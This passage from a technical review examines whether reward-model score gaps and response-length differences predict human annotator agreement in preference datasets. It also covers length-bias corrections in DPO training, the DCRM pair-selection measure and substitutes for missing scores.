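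The percentages are approximate, because even the researchers who wrote the categories often applied them differently. When three of them independently labelled the causes of disagreement in another 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6. Still, a developer who treats every dissenting vote as a mistake would be wrong about most of these pairs.

### What reward models do with these pairs

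A reward model can give diverging pairs score gaps about as large as those it gives pairs whose annotators agree. Zhang and colleagues tested 500 held-out pairs from each dataset with reward models they had trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On MultiPref, they measured the probability that a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes gave its preferred response, which rises with the score gap. This probability averaged 79% when the annotators agreed on a winner, 80% on diverging pairs, and 66% on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

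The model distinguished ties from agreed preferences, but its confidence was as high on pairs that divided people as on pairs that didn't. Two much larger public reward models also distinguished ties. Nemotron (70 billion parameters) had an average score gap of 7.33 on agreed preferences and 3.48 on ties. Skywork's average probability (27 billion parameters) fell only from 84% on agreed preferences to 76% on ties.

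The researchers then used small absolute gaps to predict which pairs people felt strongly about on both sides. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of this kind has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group, so a useless measure scores 0.5.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 |
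| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined ratings | – | 0.488 |
| Regression, all ratings | – | 0.481 |
| Skywork 27B | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.400 | – |

Every AUROC is below 0.5. The two public models had been trained on HelpSteer2, so the researchers tested them only on MultiPref. If the test sets had the same mix of pairs as the full datasets, they contained about 55 strongly diverging pairs from MultiPref and 75 from HelpSteer2. A rough calculation from these counts gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the results are indistinguishable from chance. The exception is Nemotron's, which is about two and a half standard errors below 0.5. This suggests that its score gaps may be larger on the pairs people disagree about.

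The paper describes the comparison group only as high-agreement preferences and doesn't state whether it included pairs that annotators agreed were ties. Those pairs also have small score gaps, so including them would have made the proxy look less accurate, because it would have predicted disagreement where there was none.

The regression model's results suggest that the comparison group included ties as well as agreed preferences. On HelpSteer2, the version trained on combined ratings had an average gap of 1.57 on agreed preferences, 1.34 on strongly diverging pairs and 0.86 on ties. Since diverging pairs had smaller gaps on average than agreed preferences, comparing only those two groups would probably have given an AUROC above 0.5, but it was 0.488. Including the ties would explain the lower figure, although the averages alone can't confirm that they were included.

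Removing any ties probably wouldn't make the proxy useful. Suppose ties made up a fifth of the comparison group and the AUROC against ties alone was as low as 0.30. The majority-vote Bradley–Terry model's AUROC against the remaining pairs would then be 0.50 on MultiPref and 0.53 on HelpSteer2, which is still about as good as guessing.

Whether to count ties as successes depends on how a developer plans to use the gap. If the goal is to find all the pairs without a clear winner, ties should count, and small gaps would do better at that. Small gaps give almost no help in finding the pairs people would disagree on.

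### Why the theory fails here

Majority voting discards information about disagreement, since a three-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Training on every annotator's vote instead didn't improve the AUROC, as the table shows. It made the gaps smaller, as the derivation predicts, and the average probability on MultiPref's agreed preferences fell from 79% to 67%. But confidence fell on diverging pairs too, so they remained mixed in with the rest.

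A better explanation is that a reward model can be well calibrated without being able to tell divisive pairs from unanimous ones. Suppose that 60% of the pairs in a dataset are unanimous and the other 40% split people evenly. A model that can predict the more popular response in the unanimous pairs, but can't recognize which pairs are divisive, might give its predicted winner a probability of 80% in every pair. Its calibration across the dataset would be perfect, because people would choose the predicted winner 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80% of the time, but its AUROC for detecting disagreement would be 0.5. The derivation gives the score gap for a model that has learned what share of people prefer each response in a pair, which a model may not be able to learn from the text.

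Some kinds of disagreement can't be represented by any set of scores. Suppose a question has a short, a medium and a long answer, and 70% of people always prefer the longer of two answers while 30% always prefer the shorter. Each of the three comparisons then splits 70 to 30. A reward model gives each answer one score, so the gap between short and long must equal the gap between short and medium plus the gap between medium and long. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores imply that the longer answer is preferred with a probability of 64% when short is compared with medium or medium with long, and 76% when short is compared with long. The score gap grows with the difference in length, although agreement is 70% in every comparison.

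Something like this may be happening in the diverging pairs, whose responses tend to differ visibly, for example in length, format or willingness to comply. If a reward model has learned that one side of such a difference usually wins, a bigger difference will widen the score gap. The bigger difference is also likely to divide annotators, by giving some of them a stronger reason to object.

Prompts can also differ in how consistently people choose. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which every prompt x has its own noise scale q(x):

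P(A preferred to B) = σ( (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / q(x) )

Their training method estimates a noise scale for each prompt, which can range from 1/2 to 2. A reward difference of 2 could therefore correspond to anything from 73% to 98% agreement.

In principle, an ordinary reward model could handle this by learning the reward already divided by the noise, and its score gaps would again be correct log odds. Votes can reveal only this ratio anyway, since doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves every probability unchanged. In practice, this is hard because the model has to predict from the prompt how much people will disagree, and most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data come with only one pair of responses. The researchers avoid calling their fitted scale a measure of human disagreement, because it may also reflect errors by the models used to estimate it.

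LLM judges also often pick a winner when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues used the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, and counted how often the judge named a winner instead of a tie. On MultiPref, it did so for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed preferences. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for agreed preferences (64.6%). When annotators diverged over whether a model should comply with a request, the judge usually favored compliance, choosing the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

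### Reward models that predict a distribution

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues built two versions of a reward model that predicts a range of opinions about each response instead of a single score.

The mean-variance model gives each response an average reward μ and a standard deviation s. The difference between two responses' rewards follows a bell curve, which the model divides into predicted shares of votes. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted shares resemble the annotators' actual votes.

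Two pairs of responses can have the same score gap even though people disagree much more about one of them, which a developer would want to know. For example, A's average reward might be 1 higher than B's in both pairs, while the standard deviation of each response's reward is 0.3 in the first pair and 1.5 in the second. If the two rewards are treated as independent and normally distributed, almost no one would prefer B in the first pair, but about 24% of people would in the second, including about 12% who would call B significantly better.

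To rank pairs by likely disagreement, the researchers calculate

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ · (s_A + s_B)

and look for low values. They chose the weight λ using 500 separate pairs. The ordinary absolute gap is the special case in which λ is zero.

Their other version is a classifier that predicts what share of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. They measure divisiveness by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. The product is largest, at 0.25, when half the annotators would give a 1 and half a 5, and it's zero when either share is zero. This version needs individual ratings, so the researchers could train it only on HelpSteer2.

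| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean-variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new mean-variance model was as good as the Bradley–Terry model at choosing the preferred response and better at detecting disagreement. The earlier method, which other researchers proposed in 2023, trains only on which response won, so it ignores ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. It also treats the two responses' rewards as independent. Its lower scores suggest that the richer labels account for some of the new model's advantage. A developer whose dataset has only one binary label per pair can't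 train the new model until someone collects several graded votes on at least a sample of pairs.

An AUROC of 0.65 is also modest. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width and 15% of pairs were strongly diverging, about 28% of the pairs flagged in the top 15% would actually be strongly diverging. That is nearly twice the 15% expected from flagging pairs at random, but most of the flagged pairs would still be false alarms.

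The method may be more useful at the very top of a ranking. Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and inspected the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and another 8 prompts were underspecified. They give no count for randomly chosen prompts, so it's hard to tell how much the ranking contributed to these numbers.

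### Whether people's own strength ratings predict agreement

A reward model's failure to predict agreement would be less surprising if people's own reports of certainty couldn't predict it either. A strong rating from one annotator doesn't guarantee that others agree. In both of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on more than one pair in ten. Strong ratings could still go with higher agreement on average.

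People may repeat strong preferences more reliably than slight ones, but the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was too small to establish this. Overall, participants made the same choice in 68% of repeated comparisons, which still limits how accurately any scorer could predict their labels. If we ignore ties and assume that a participant chooses response A with probability p each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 68% when p is 0.8. A scorer that always picked the response each participant tended to favour would therefore match only about 80% of their labels. If p varied from pair to pair, the limit would be even lower. For the "much better" choices, which participants repeated 74% of the time, the same calculation gives about 85%.

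Existing scorers were well below that ceiling. On the study's 291 clear preferences, several ready-made reward models averaged 58.8% accuracy, and an LLM judge reached 59.6%. Participants' inconsistency can't explain a shortfall of 25 points. The study compared answers written with and without access to a user's personal history, and the automatic scorers chose the personalized answers much more often than the users did. When a scorer systematically favors something people don't, it can give a large score gap in favor of the answer people like less.

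Research presented in 2025 at CoMeDi, a workshop on disagreement in annotation, found that language models match humans poorly on the strength of a preference. An LLM judge may therefore choose the same response as an annotator but misjudge how much better the annotator thinks it is.

### Which kind of certainty the gap tracks

The score gap most closely matches preference strength, loosely defined. Average gaps were smaller when people had little preference between two responses and larger when they agreed on a winner. Gaps also seem to be larger when annotators have strong but opposing preferences. For the regression model on HelpSteer2, the average gap was 1.22 across all diverging pairs but 1.34 when annotators felt strongly on both sides. The gap therefore seems to reflect how much two responses differ in ways that matter to somebody. If it measured agreement or the average preference,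 opposing views should have pulled it toward zero. This interpretation of the gap rests on a few averages, and the evidence on LLM judges suggests that the gap only roughly matches human ratings of preference strength.

The signed gap can also help check whether a label is correct. *CAMEL*'s accuracy curve is consistent with the earlier finding that GPT-4 usually agreed with labels that had large positive gaps and disagreed with those that had large negative ones. Both results depend on another model or a dataset label being right, so they can't rule out errors that scorers and annotators share. None of these studies compared score gaps with how consistently people repeat their choices.

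The claim that the score gap predicts human agreement has the weakest support of those researchers have tested, even though it has the neatest derivation. A gap near zero makes it reasonable to suspect that two responses are about equally good. A large gap isn't reliable evidence that people would agree on which is better, so a developer who needs to know that will have to collect several votes per pair on at least some of the pairs.

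## What a difference in length reveals

Unlike a score gap, a length difference requires no scorer, so anyone can compute it from the texts in any preference dataset. People, reward models and LLM judges often prefer the longer of two responses, a tendency that is well documented. Treating the length difference as a sign of certainty also assumes that a larger difference predicts the winner more reliably and that annotators are surer of those labels, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

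### Three ways to measure the difference

The signed length difference is the number of tokens in the chosen response minus the number in the rejected one. The absolute difference drops the sign. The relative difference divides the absolute difference by the length of the longer response, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short response than in a long one. The relative difference is 67% between responses of 10 and 30 tokens, but 2% between responses of 1,000 and 1,020 tokens.

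These are the values for the six invented pairs used earlier, sorted by absolute difference:

| Pair | Tokens, chosen / rejected | Signed | Absolute | Relative | Votes for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 420 / 120 | 300 | 300 | 71% | 3 of 5 |
| C | 90 / 310 | −220 | 220 | 71% | 4 of 5 |
| F | 260 / 200 | 60 | 60 | 23% | 4 of 5 |
| A | 180 / 170 | 10 | 10 | 6% | 5 of 5 |
| B | 150 / 145 | 5 | 5 | 3% | 3 of 5 |
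| E | 60 / 62 | −2 | 2 | 3% | 5 of 5 |

When the pairs are ranked by length difference, pair D, on which the annotators split three to two, comes first, and pair E, on which they were unanimous, comes last. Ranking by relative difference gives the same order. This order is right for three of the twelve comparisons between pairs with different numbers of votes. Guessing would get six right on average, and the score gaps got seven. These data are invented, so they aren't evidence against the proxy, but they show how it could fail. Two short answers can differ in a way every annotator notices, and annotators can disagree about whether a long answer is better than a short one.

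All three measures depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a language model reads. If one tokenizer produces 30% more tokens than another for every text, absolute differences grow by 30%, but relative differences and the order of the pairs stay the same. The order can change when tokenizers treat some kinds of text differently. A prose answer of 100 tokens and a code answer of 90 might become 100 and 130 with a tokenizer that counts each space of indentation, which reverses the sign of the difference. A developer should therefore count every response with the same tokenizer and leave out the prompt and any formatting markers. Markers add the same number of tokens to both responses, so they don't change the absolute difference but shrink the relative one.

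Truncation distorts length differences more, because it affects the largest ones most. Suppose a training pipeline cuts every response at 512 tokens. For a pair of responses with 300 and 1,500 tokens, the absolute difference drops from 1,200 to 212 and the relative difference from 80% to 41%. A pair with 600 and 1,500 tokens becomes a tie. The lengths should come from the texts the annotators saw. If a response hit the model's output limit during generation, its recorded length is correct, but annotators may have rejected it for stopping in the middle of a sentence.

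### How well length predicts the winner

Several human datasets show a modest preference for longer responses. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling* that the chosen response was the longer one in 59.78% of their test pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations ranked by people. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen responses in Anthropic's HH dataset average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps are only about a twentieth of a standard deviation in HH and a fifth in the summaries, because lengths vary so much within each dataset.

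People may choose the longer response for good reason, since it often contains more of what they asked for. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares outputs constructed to differ in quality, and in 99.3% of the human comparisons the better output was also the longer one. Annotators picked the better output 66.9% of the time, so they must have picked the longer one about equally often. These figures can't distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for length.

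In other settings, longer responses aren't better in the way that matters most. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that the preferred responses to clinical cases are systematically longer, but that they tend to score lower on the safety-critical parts of the rubric, whether the case description is short or long. Ranking these pairs by how much longer the chosen response is wouldn't help a developer identify which labels a doctor should trust.

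Reward models also learn from the labels to favor longer responses. Cai and colleagues trained several reward models on OpenAssistant, then tested them with the prompts removed or replaced with unrelated ones. Nearly all of them still matched more than 60% of the labels, close to their accuracy with the correct prompts, and they preferred the same response as before in over 85% of cases. Scores also rose almost linearly with length. A model could get some of this accuracy from qualities visible without the prompt, such as clear writing, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

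To separate length from quality, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, once with the chosen response longer and once with it shorter, while keeping the meaning similar. Always picking the longer response would be right half the time on the rewritten pairs. The reward models' accuracy fell, in most cases to 60% or less, though the rewriting may also have blurred real differences in quality, which would account for some of the fall. When a prompt set a word limit and only one of two otherwise suitable responses met it, the models chose correctly about half the time. They favoured longer responses but could not tell whether a response was the length the user had requested.

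Length affects some LLM judges more than others. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave responses lengthened by copying their own text a much higher win rate than the 70-billion-parameter version did. The larger model's results were consistent with GPT-4's. Copied text adds length without adding information, so a preference for these responses is clearer evidence of bias than a preference for long answers in general.

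The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model has a further connection to length, which comes from its formula. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum too:

r(x, y) = β · Σ log( π(token) / π_ref(token) )

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Suppose β = 0.1 and the log ratio averages 0.05 per token in both responses of pair D. The chosen response gets 0.1 × 0.05 × 420 = 2.1 and the rejected one gets 0.6. That is a gap of 1.5, or a probability of 82%, although the two responses are equally good token for token. With an average log ratio of −0.05, the longer response would lose by the same amount.

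In *MWPO*, a paper on weighting preference pairs in DPO training, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that implicit reward gaps rose with the signed length difference in their data. They suggest that training on data with longer chosen responses makes the problem worse because it also raises the reward per token. Even when the chosen responses in the training data were only slightly longer, Park and colleagues' models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data after ordinary DPO. An implicit reward gap that agrees with the length difference is therefore weak confirmation, because length may have produced the gap.

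### From a token count to a probability

A token count has no meaning as a level of confidence until labels show how much a token is worth. To find out, one can put the two responses in each pair in random order, call them A and B, and fit

P(A preferred to B) = σ( b · (length of A − length of B) )

Without the random order, A would always win. The formula is a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's score is b times its length, so a positive b means longer responses tend to win. The estimated probability that a person would agree with a given label is σ(b × signed length difference), which is below 50% when the label goes against the usual direction.

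Fitting this formula to the thirty votes in the invented example gives a b of about −0.0004, which puts the probability for every label between 47% and 52%. Pair D, whose responses differ by 300 tokens, gets 47%, and pair E, whose responses differ by two, gets 50%. The standard error of b is roughly 0.0024, six times the size of the estimate, so we can't tell from these votes whether people prefer longer or shorter responses. Ranking the pairs by length difference would treat D's label as the most certain, which the votes don't support.

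This formula also assumes the very thing that needs testing, because every extra token adds the same amount to the log odds. If b were 0.01, a difference of 300 tokens would imply 95% agreement and one of 600 would imply 99.8%. A more flexible model separates the advantage of being longer at all from the advantage of being much longer:

P(longer response preferred) = σ( a + c · ln(1 + absolute length difference) )

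Suppose longer responses win 60% of the time, whether they are longer by 5 tokens or 500. The fit would give a = 0.41 and c = 0, and would assign a probability of 60% to every label that favours the longer response and 40% to every label that favours the shorter one. Knowing which response is longer would help somewhat in predicting the label, but sorting pairs by the size of the difference would rank pairs that should all get the same estimate. The proxy makes sense only if c is clearly above zero on labels that weren't used for the fit.

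In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) use a related regression to estimate what a judge would prefer if the lengths were equal. Their method turns about 20 preference pairs into written instructions for a language model, and they compare its answers with those of a DPO-trained version. They regress the LLM judge's verdict on the difference in characters, then apply σ to the intercept to get the win rate at a difference of zero. The intercept is informative because A always comes from one system and B from the other. If the responses were in random order, it would show only whether the judge favours the first position.

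On questions from Stack Exchange and on a coding dataset, the instructed model gave much longer answers than the DPO-trained model. Its win rates were 83% and 82%, and adjusting for length did not change them. The largest shift across all of Krishnan and colleagues' comparisons was nine points. A developer who sorted the answers from these two datasets by length would have found large differences alongside one-sided verdicts, and might have concluded that length was a good proxy for certainty. But in the regression, length accounted for almost none of the judge's preference.

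### Whether a larger difference makes people surer

Direct comparisons of length difference with annotator agreement are hard to find, and perhaps nobody has published one. *JudgmentBench* comes closest, with data on how often people picked the better output at different absolute gaps in word count. They picked it 64.0% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest gaps. If the quarters were equal in size, the other three averaged about 68%. A regression on the logarithm of the gap found no clear evidence that the rate rose with the gap (p = 0.206). The paper concludes that the results are consistent with judges responding more to which output is longer than to how much longer it is.

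The test could easily have missed a real increase of a few percentage points, because the lowest quarter had 383 comparisons, which gives its rate a standard error of about 2.5 points. But an increase that small would be of little use for ranking. A more serious limitation for most preference datasets is that the gaps in the lowest quarter ran from 3 to 337 words. Responses in HH average fewer than 80 tokens, so nearly every HH pair would fall within this quarter, and the test provides little information about differences within it. The rate is also an average over pairs, so, like a judge's accuracy, it can't separate unanimous pairs from divisive ones.

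*AsymmetryZero* (2026) directly measures disagreement among juries of language models judging whether single responses met particular criteria. When log response length rose by one standard deviation, the odds of more severe disagreement among the stronger models were multiplied by 1.10, with a plausible range from 0.83 to 1.47. The choice of models had a much larger effect, as juries of smaller models had about 7.6 times the odds of more severe disagreement. These results don't show how length differences relate to disagreement over pairs of responses, since two long responses can be equally long.

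Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences is the main reason to doubt length difference as a proxy for certainty. Verbosity was a factor in 38% of the disagreements they sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. In those cases annotators disagreed about length itself, so a bigger difference could easily divide them further.

These percentages rule out the assumption that a large length difference makes the better response obvious, since such a difference often makes the choice depend on the reader. They don't prove that large differences predict disagreement, because they describe only pairs on which annotators disagreed. If pairs on which annotators agreed differ in length just as often, length difference couldn't distinguish the two groups, and a large difference wouldn't make disagreement more likely.

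### Length as a measure of difficulty

In a Stanford University course report, Sun and Satish (2025) define length difference as a measure of difficulty for curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. They also define a measure based on reward margin, another name for the score gap. In their experiments with DPO on UltraFeedback, ordering the pairs by reward margin gave a score of 1.081, compared with 1.150 for the best run that ordered them by prompt complexity and 1.125 for tuned DPO with no curriculum. The results table has no row for length difference, so the report provides no evidence about whether that proxy works.

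The result for reward margin is also hard to interpret. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the scores differ by a few hundredths. The reward model that supplied the margins also judged the trained models. That should, if anything, have helped the margin-based run, yet it scored below DPO without a curriculum.

Using length this way also requires deciding whether large or small differences count as easy. If length difference is treated like the reward margin, large differences are easy, so training on the invented pairs would start with D and end with E. The disagreements over verbosity suggest the opposite order, starting with pairs of similar length, where annotators must have chosen on some other basis. Sorting by signed difference would be worse than either, because training would start with the pairs whose preferred answer is longer by the most. Readers can't interpret a report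 of a length-based curriculum unless it states which order was used.

### Giving long winners less weight

Several training methods treat a length difference as a reason to trust a pair less. Park and colleagues add a penalty for length to the goal of RLHF and derive a new loss from it:

loss = −log σ( implicit reward gap + α · signed length difference )

The length term accounts for part of the preference in advance, so the model has less to learn from a long winner. At the start of training, the implicit reward gap is zero. With α = 0.01, which the researchers used for HH, pair D already has a predicted probability of σ(3), or 95%, and pushes on the model with a force of only 5%. Pair C, whose chosen response is 220 tokens shorter, pushes with a force of 90%. For a pair with equal lengths, the force is 50%. When Park and colleagues compared models with similar average lengths, those trained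 with the penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH and about 15% higher on the Reddit summaries. (Anyone copying the formula from *MWPO* should check the sign, since the length term there has a minus in front of it, which would give long winners more weight.)

Xu and colleagues argue that the added term is hard to tune, because implicit rewards vary widely in size between models and datasets. They multiply the loss for each pair by a separate weight instead:

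length-controlled weight = σ( λ · (rejected length − chosen length) )

With λ = 0.01, this gives the same 5% for pair D and 90% for pair C. It equals the force in Park and colleagues' method at the start of training, but then stays fixed instead of interacting with the implicit rewards.

The weight depends on the sign of the difference, so it is not a measure of certainty based on the absolute difference with the order reversed. Pair C has the second-largest absolute difference and gets the most weight. This is reasonable if people usually lean toward longer responses, because an annotator who picks the shorter one probably had a reason. But the label might also be a slip. Xu and colleagues therefore combine the length-controlled weight with a second one, σ(implicit reward gap), which is small when the model being trained disagrees with the label:

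mixed weight = (reward weight)^α × (length-controlled weight)^(1 − α)

Here α sets the balance between the two weights and is unrelated to Park and colleagues' penalty. If we used the scores in the invented table as implicit rewards and set α to 0.5, the mixed weight would be 67% for pair A, 41% for C and 20% for D.

Xu and colleagues tested the mixed weight on four models using AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark has an LLM judge compare a model's answers with GPT-4's and adjusts the win rate for length.

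| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, mixed weight | Average length, DPO | Average length, mixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.1% | 23.8% | 1,719 | 1,557 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.2% | 12.9% | 1,871 | 1,656 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6% | 14.9% | 1,960 | 1,816 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.1% | 49.5% | 1,883 | 1,703 |

The method beat DPO on every model while producing shorter answers. Its gain over the best competing method was much smaller, at 0.3 percentage points for Mistral. On grade-school maths problems, Mistral scored 42.6% before preference training, 33.1% after DPO and 30.0% after training with the mixed weight.

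When used alone, the reward weight raised win rates above DPO's but made answers longer, as expected if winners with larger implicit reward gaps tend to be longer. The length-controlled weight, also used alone, made answers more than 20% shorter than DPO's. It improved win rates at moderate strengths, but at high strengths the answers began to leave out important information. These experiments show that discounting long winners can improve a trained model, but they did not measure whether annotators were less sure of the labels that received low weights.

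### Dividing the score gap by the total difference

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, discount every kind of surface difference, including length. They reason that a model learns from all the ways in which the chosen response differs from the rejected one, relevant or not, so a good pair should have a large score gap and otherwise similar texts. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

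DCRM = ( σ(signed score gap) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

The edit distance e is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The term p is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model.

The lengths of the two responses bound the edit distance e. It is at least the difference in length, since each missing token takes an insertion, and at most the length of the longer response. So e is between 300 and 420 for pair D and between 10 and 180 for pair A. Pair A also has the larger score gap, so if p is the same for both pairs, A ranks above D however many words the responses share. Ranking the pairs by absolute length difference gives the opposite order.

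Huang and Goyal tested the measure by training models on many datasets built from UltraFeedback prompts and recording how much each model improved on AlpacaEval. A dataset's average DCRM correlated with the improvement at 0.59. The correlation was 0.43 for the score gap alone and −0.51 for edit distance, so datasets with larger surface differences tended to produce worse models. These correlations are between whole datasets whose responses came from different models, so the source of the responses could explain some of the pattern.

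Two of the study's datasets contained the same pairs and differed only in their labels. Each pair had one response from a Gemma model and one from a weaker Mistral model. A reward model picked the winner in the first dataset, while the Gemma response always won in the second, and the labels differed on roughly 30% of pairs. A small Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 14.2% before training, 20.0% after training on the reward model's labels, and 10.3% after training on the labels that always favoured Gemma. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the absolute length differences, because they were identical in both datasets.

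Huang and Goyal also used DCRM to build better pairs. From several responses to each prompt, they chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of following the usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. This reduced the score gap but made the paired responses more similar. With five responses per prompt from the model being trained, the method raised Llama 3.2's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. Llama 2's rose only from 22.36% to 22.41%, perhaps because its responses were already similar. The largest gain, from 20.0% to 24.5%, came from the Gemma and Mistral pairs, but the original dataset had only one response from each model, so some of the gain may come from having more candidates.

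Removing parts of the formula shows that the score gap accounts for most of the improvement in win rate. When the researchers selected Llama 2's pairs by surface similarity alone, its win rate was 14.8%, not far above the 12.6% it had before training. The effect of edit distance was less clear, since removing it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval to 24.0% but lowered it on Arena-Hard from 16.1% to 14.6%.

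A developer who wants to use DCRM with a different reward model should first check the size of its score gaps. In Huang and Goyal's datasets, the average gap was between 0.01 and 0.05. For gaps this small, the numerator, σ(gap) − 0.5, is almost exactly a quarter of the gap, so doubling the gap doubles the numerator. If a reward model's gaps are several points wide, the numerator levels off. Gaps of 3 and 6 give 0.45 and 0.50, so the surface difference determines nearly the whole ranking. Dividing the gaps by a suitable temperature before applying the formula would prevent this.

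## Ranking pairs when scores are missing

Ranking pairs by score gap requires a score for each response, and many datasets don't have them. Sometimes the collectors had ratings but discarded them. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reducing ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice. A pair rated 5 and 2 then looks the same in the file as a pair rated 4 and 3. Before looking for a substitute, a developer should check whether the original source still has the ratings.

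### Three kinds of missing scores

If no pair has scores, a developer can apply one substitute to the whole dataset, so at least every pair gets a value in the same units.

When only some pairs have scores, the missing scores usually cluster, because someone merged a scored dataset with an unscored one. Counting the missing scores separately for each source, language and task shows these clusters, which a single figure such as "80% scored" hides.

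Placeholders are harder to spot because no cell is empty. Some software fills missing numbers with zeros when it loads a file. If both scores in a pair become zero, the gap is also zero and the preference looks uncertain. If only one becomes zero, the gap equals the absolute value of the other score, which can be large because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. For a model whose scores run from −12 to −8, one filled-in zero makes a gap of about 10.

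Listing the most common score values in each source can reveal placeholders. A reward model almost never outputs exactly 0, so thousands of exact zeros didn't come from the model. On a judge's scale of 1 to 10, values of 0 or −1 are equally suspicious. A default of 5, entered whenever the software couldn't read the judge's answer, falls within the scale and shows up only as an unusual number of 5s. Some files also give every chosen response a 1 and every rejected response a 0, so the gap is 1 for every pair and only repeats the label.

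### Substitutes that need a model

These are the main substitutes, in the order a developer should usually try them:

| Substitute | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | Two model runs per pair | How far apart the model scores the responses |
| Implicit reward gap | Four runs per pair, plus a DPO-trained model and its reference model | How much more preference training raised the probability of one response |
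| Reference model's likelihood gap | Two runs per pair | How much more predictable one text is than the other |
| Small LLM judge | One or two runs per pair, plus human labels if the judge needs training | The judge's confidence in its own choice |
| Vote counts | Nothing, if the source kept them | Annotator agreement |
| Which model wrote each response | Nothing, if the source recorded it | Which model is usually better |
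| Length difference | Nothing | How much longer one response is |
| No ranking | Nothing | Nothing |

This order assumes that the developer wants something close to the missing score gap. If the developer instead wants to find pairs on which people agree, vote counts belong at the top, because every option ranked above them here is a model's estimate.

The first choice is an existing reward model, because it puts all the pairs on one scale. It should score every pair, including those that already have scores from another model. A second reward model is worth running on a sample, because *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs selected for their large gaps under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another with a similar benchmark ranking.

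The next choice is the implicit reward gap. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, point out that the two models used to compute it needn't be related to the model one plans to train. If no suitable model is available, a small one may be enough. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 random pairs, and its gaps correlated strongly with those from a 1-billion-parameter version.

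However, the implicit gap and the reward model's gap correlated only weakly on UltraFeedback, and some pairs with large positive implicit gaps had strongly negative gaps under the reward model. When the two disagree, either can be right. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) shows a pair in which the label favours a wrong answer. The implicit reward was −8.9 for that answer and −3.4 for the correct one, giving a signed gap of −5.5, which correctly indicates that the label is wrong.

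A cheaper option uses the reference model alone. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, divide the log-probability of each response by its length in tokens and take the absolute difference:

likelihood gap = | log π_ref(chosen|x) / chosen length − log π_ref(rejected|x) / rejected length |

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −200, and the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −150. Their average log-probabilities per token are −1 and −1.5, so the gap is 0.5. Without dividing by length, the longer response would look less likely simply because it has more tokens.

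The absolute value of the likelihood gap matters because the reference model often assigns a higher likelihood to the wrong response. Diwan and colleagues argue that a large gap still indicates that one response is clearly better, whichever response is more likely under the model. They tested this on UltraFeedback by comparing the likelihood gap with the difference between GPT-4's ratings of the two responses. When they set a higher threshold for the likelihood gap, the pairs above it had larger rating differences on average.

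That is a test against GPT-4, and it doesn't show whether people would agree on the winner. It also uses averages over groups of pairs, which can rise smoothly even when the gap orders individual pairs badly. A garbled response or an unusual style can also produce a large gap. So can a very short response, because an average over ten tokens varies more than one over five hundred.

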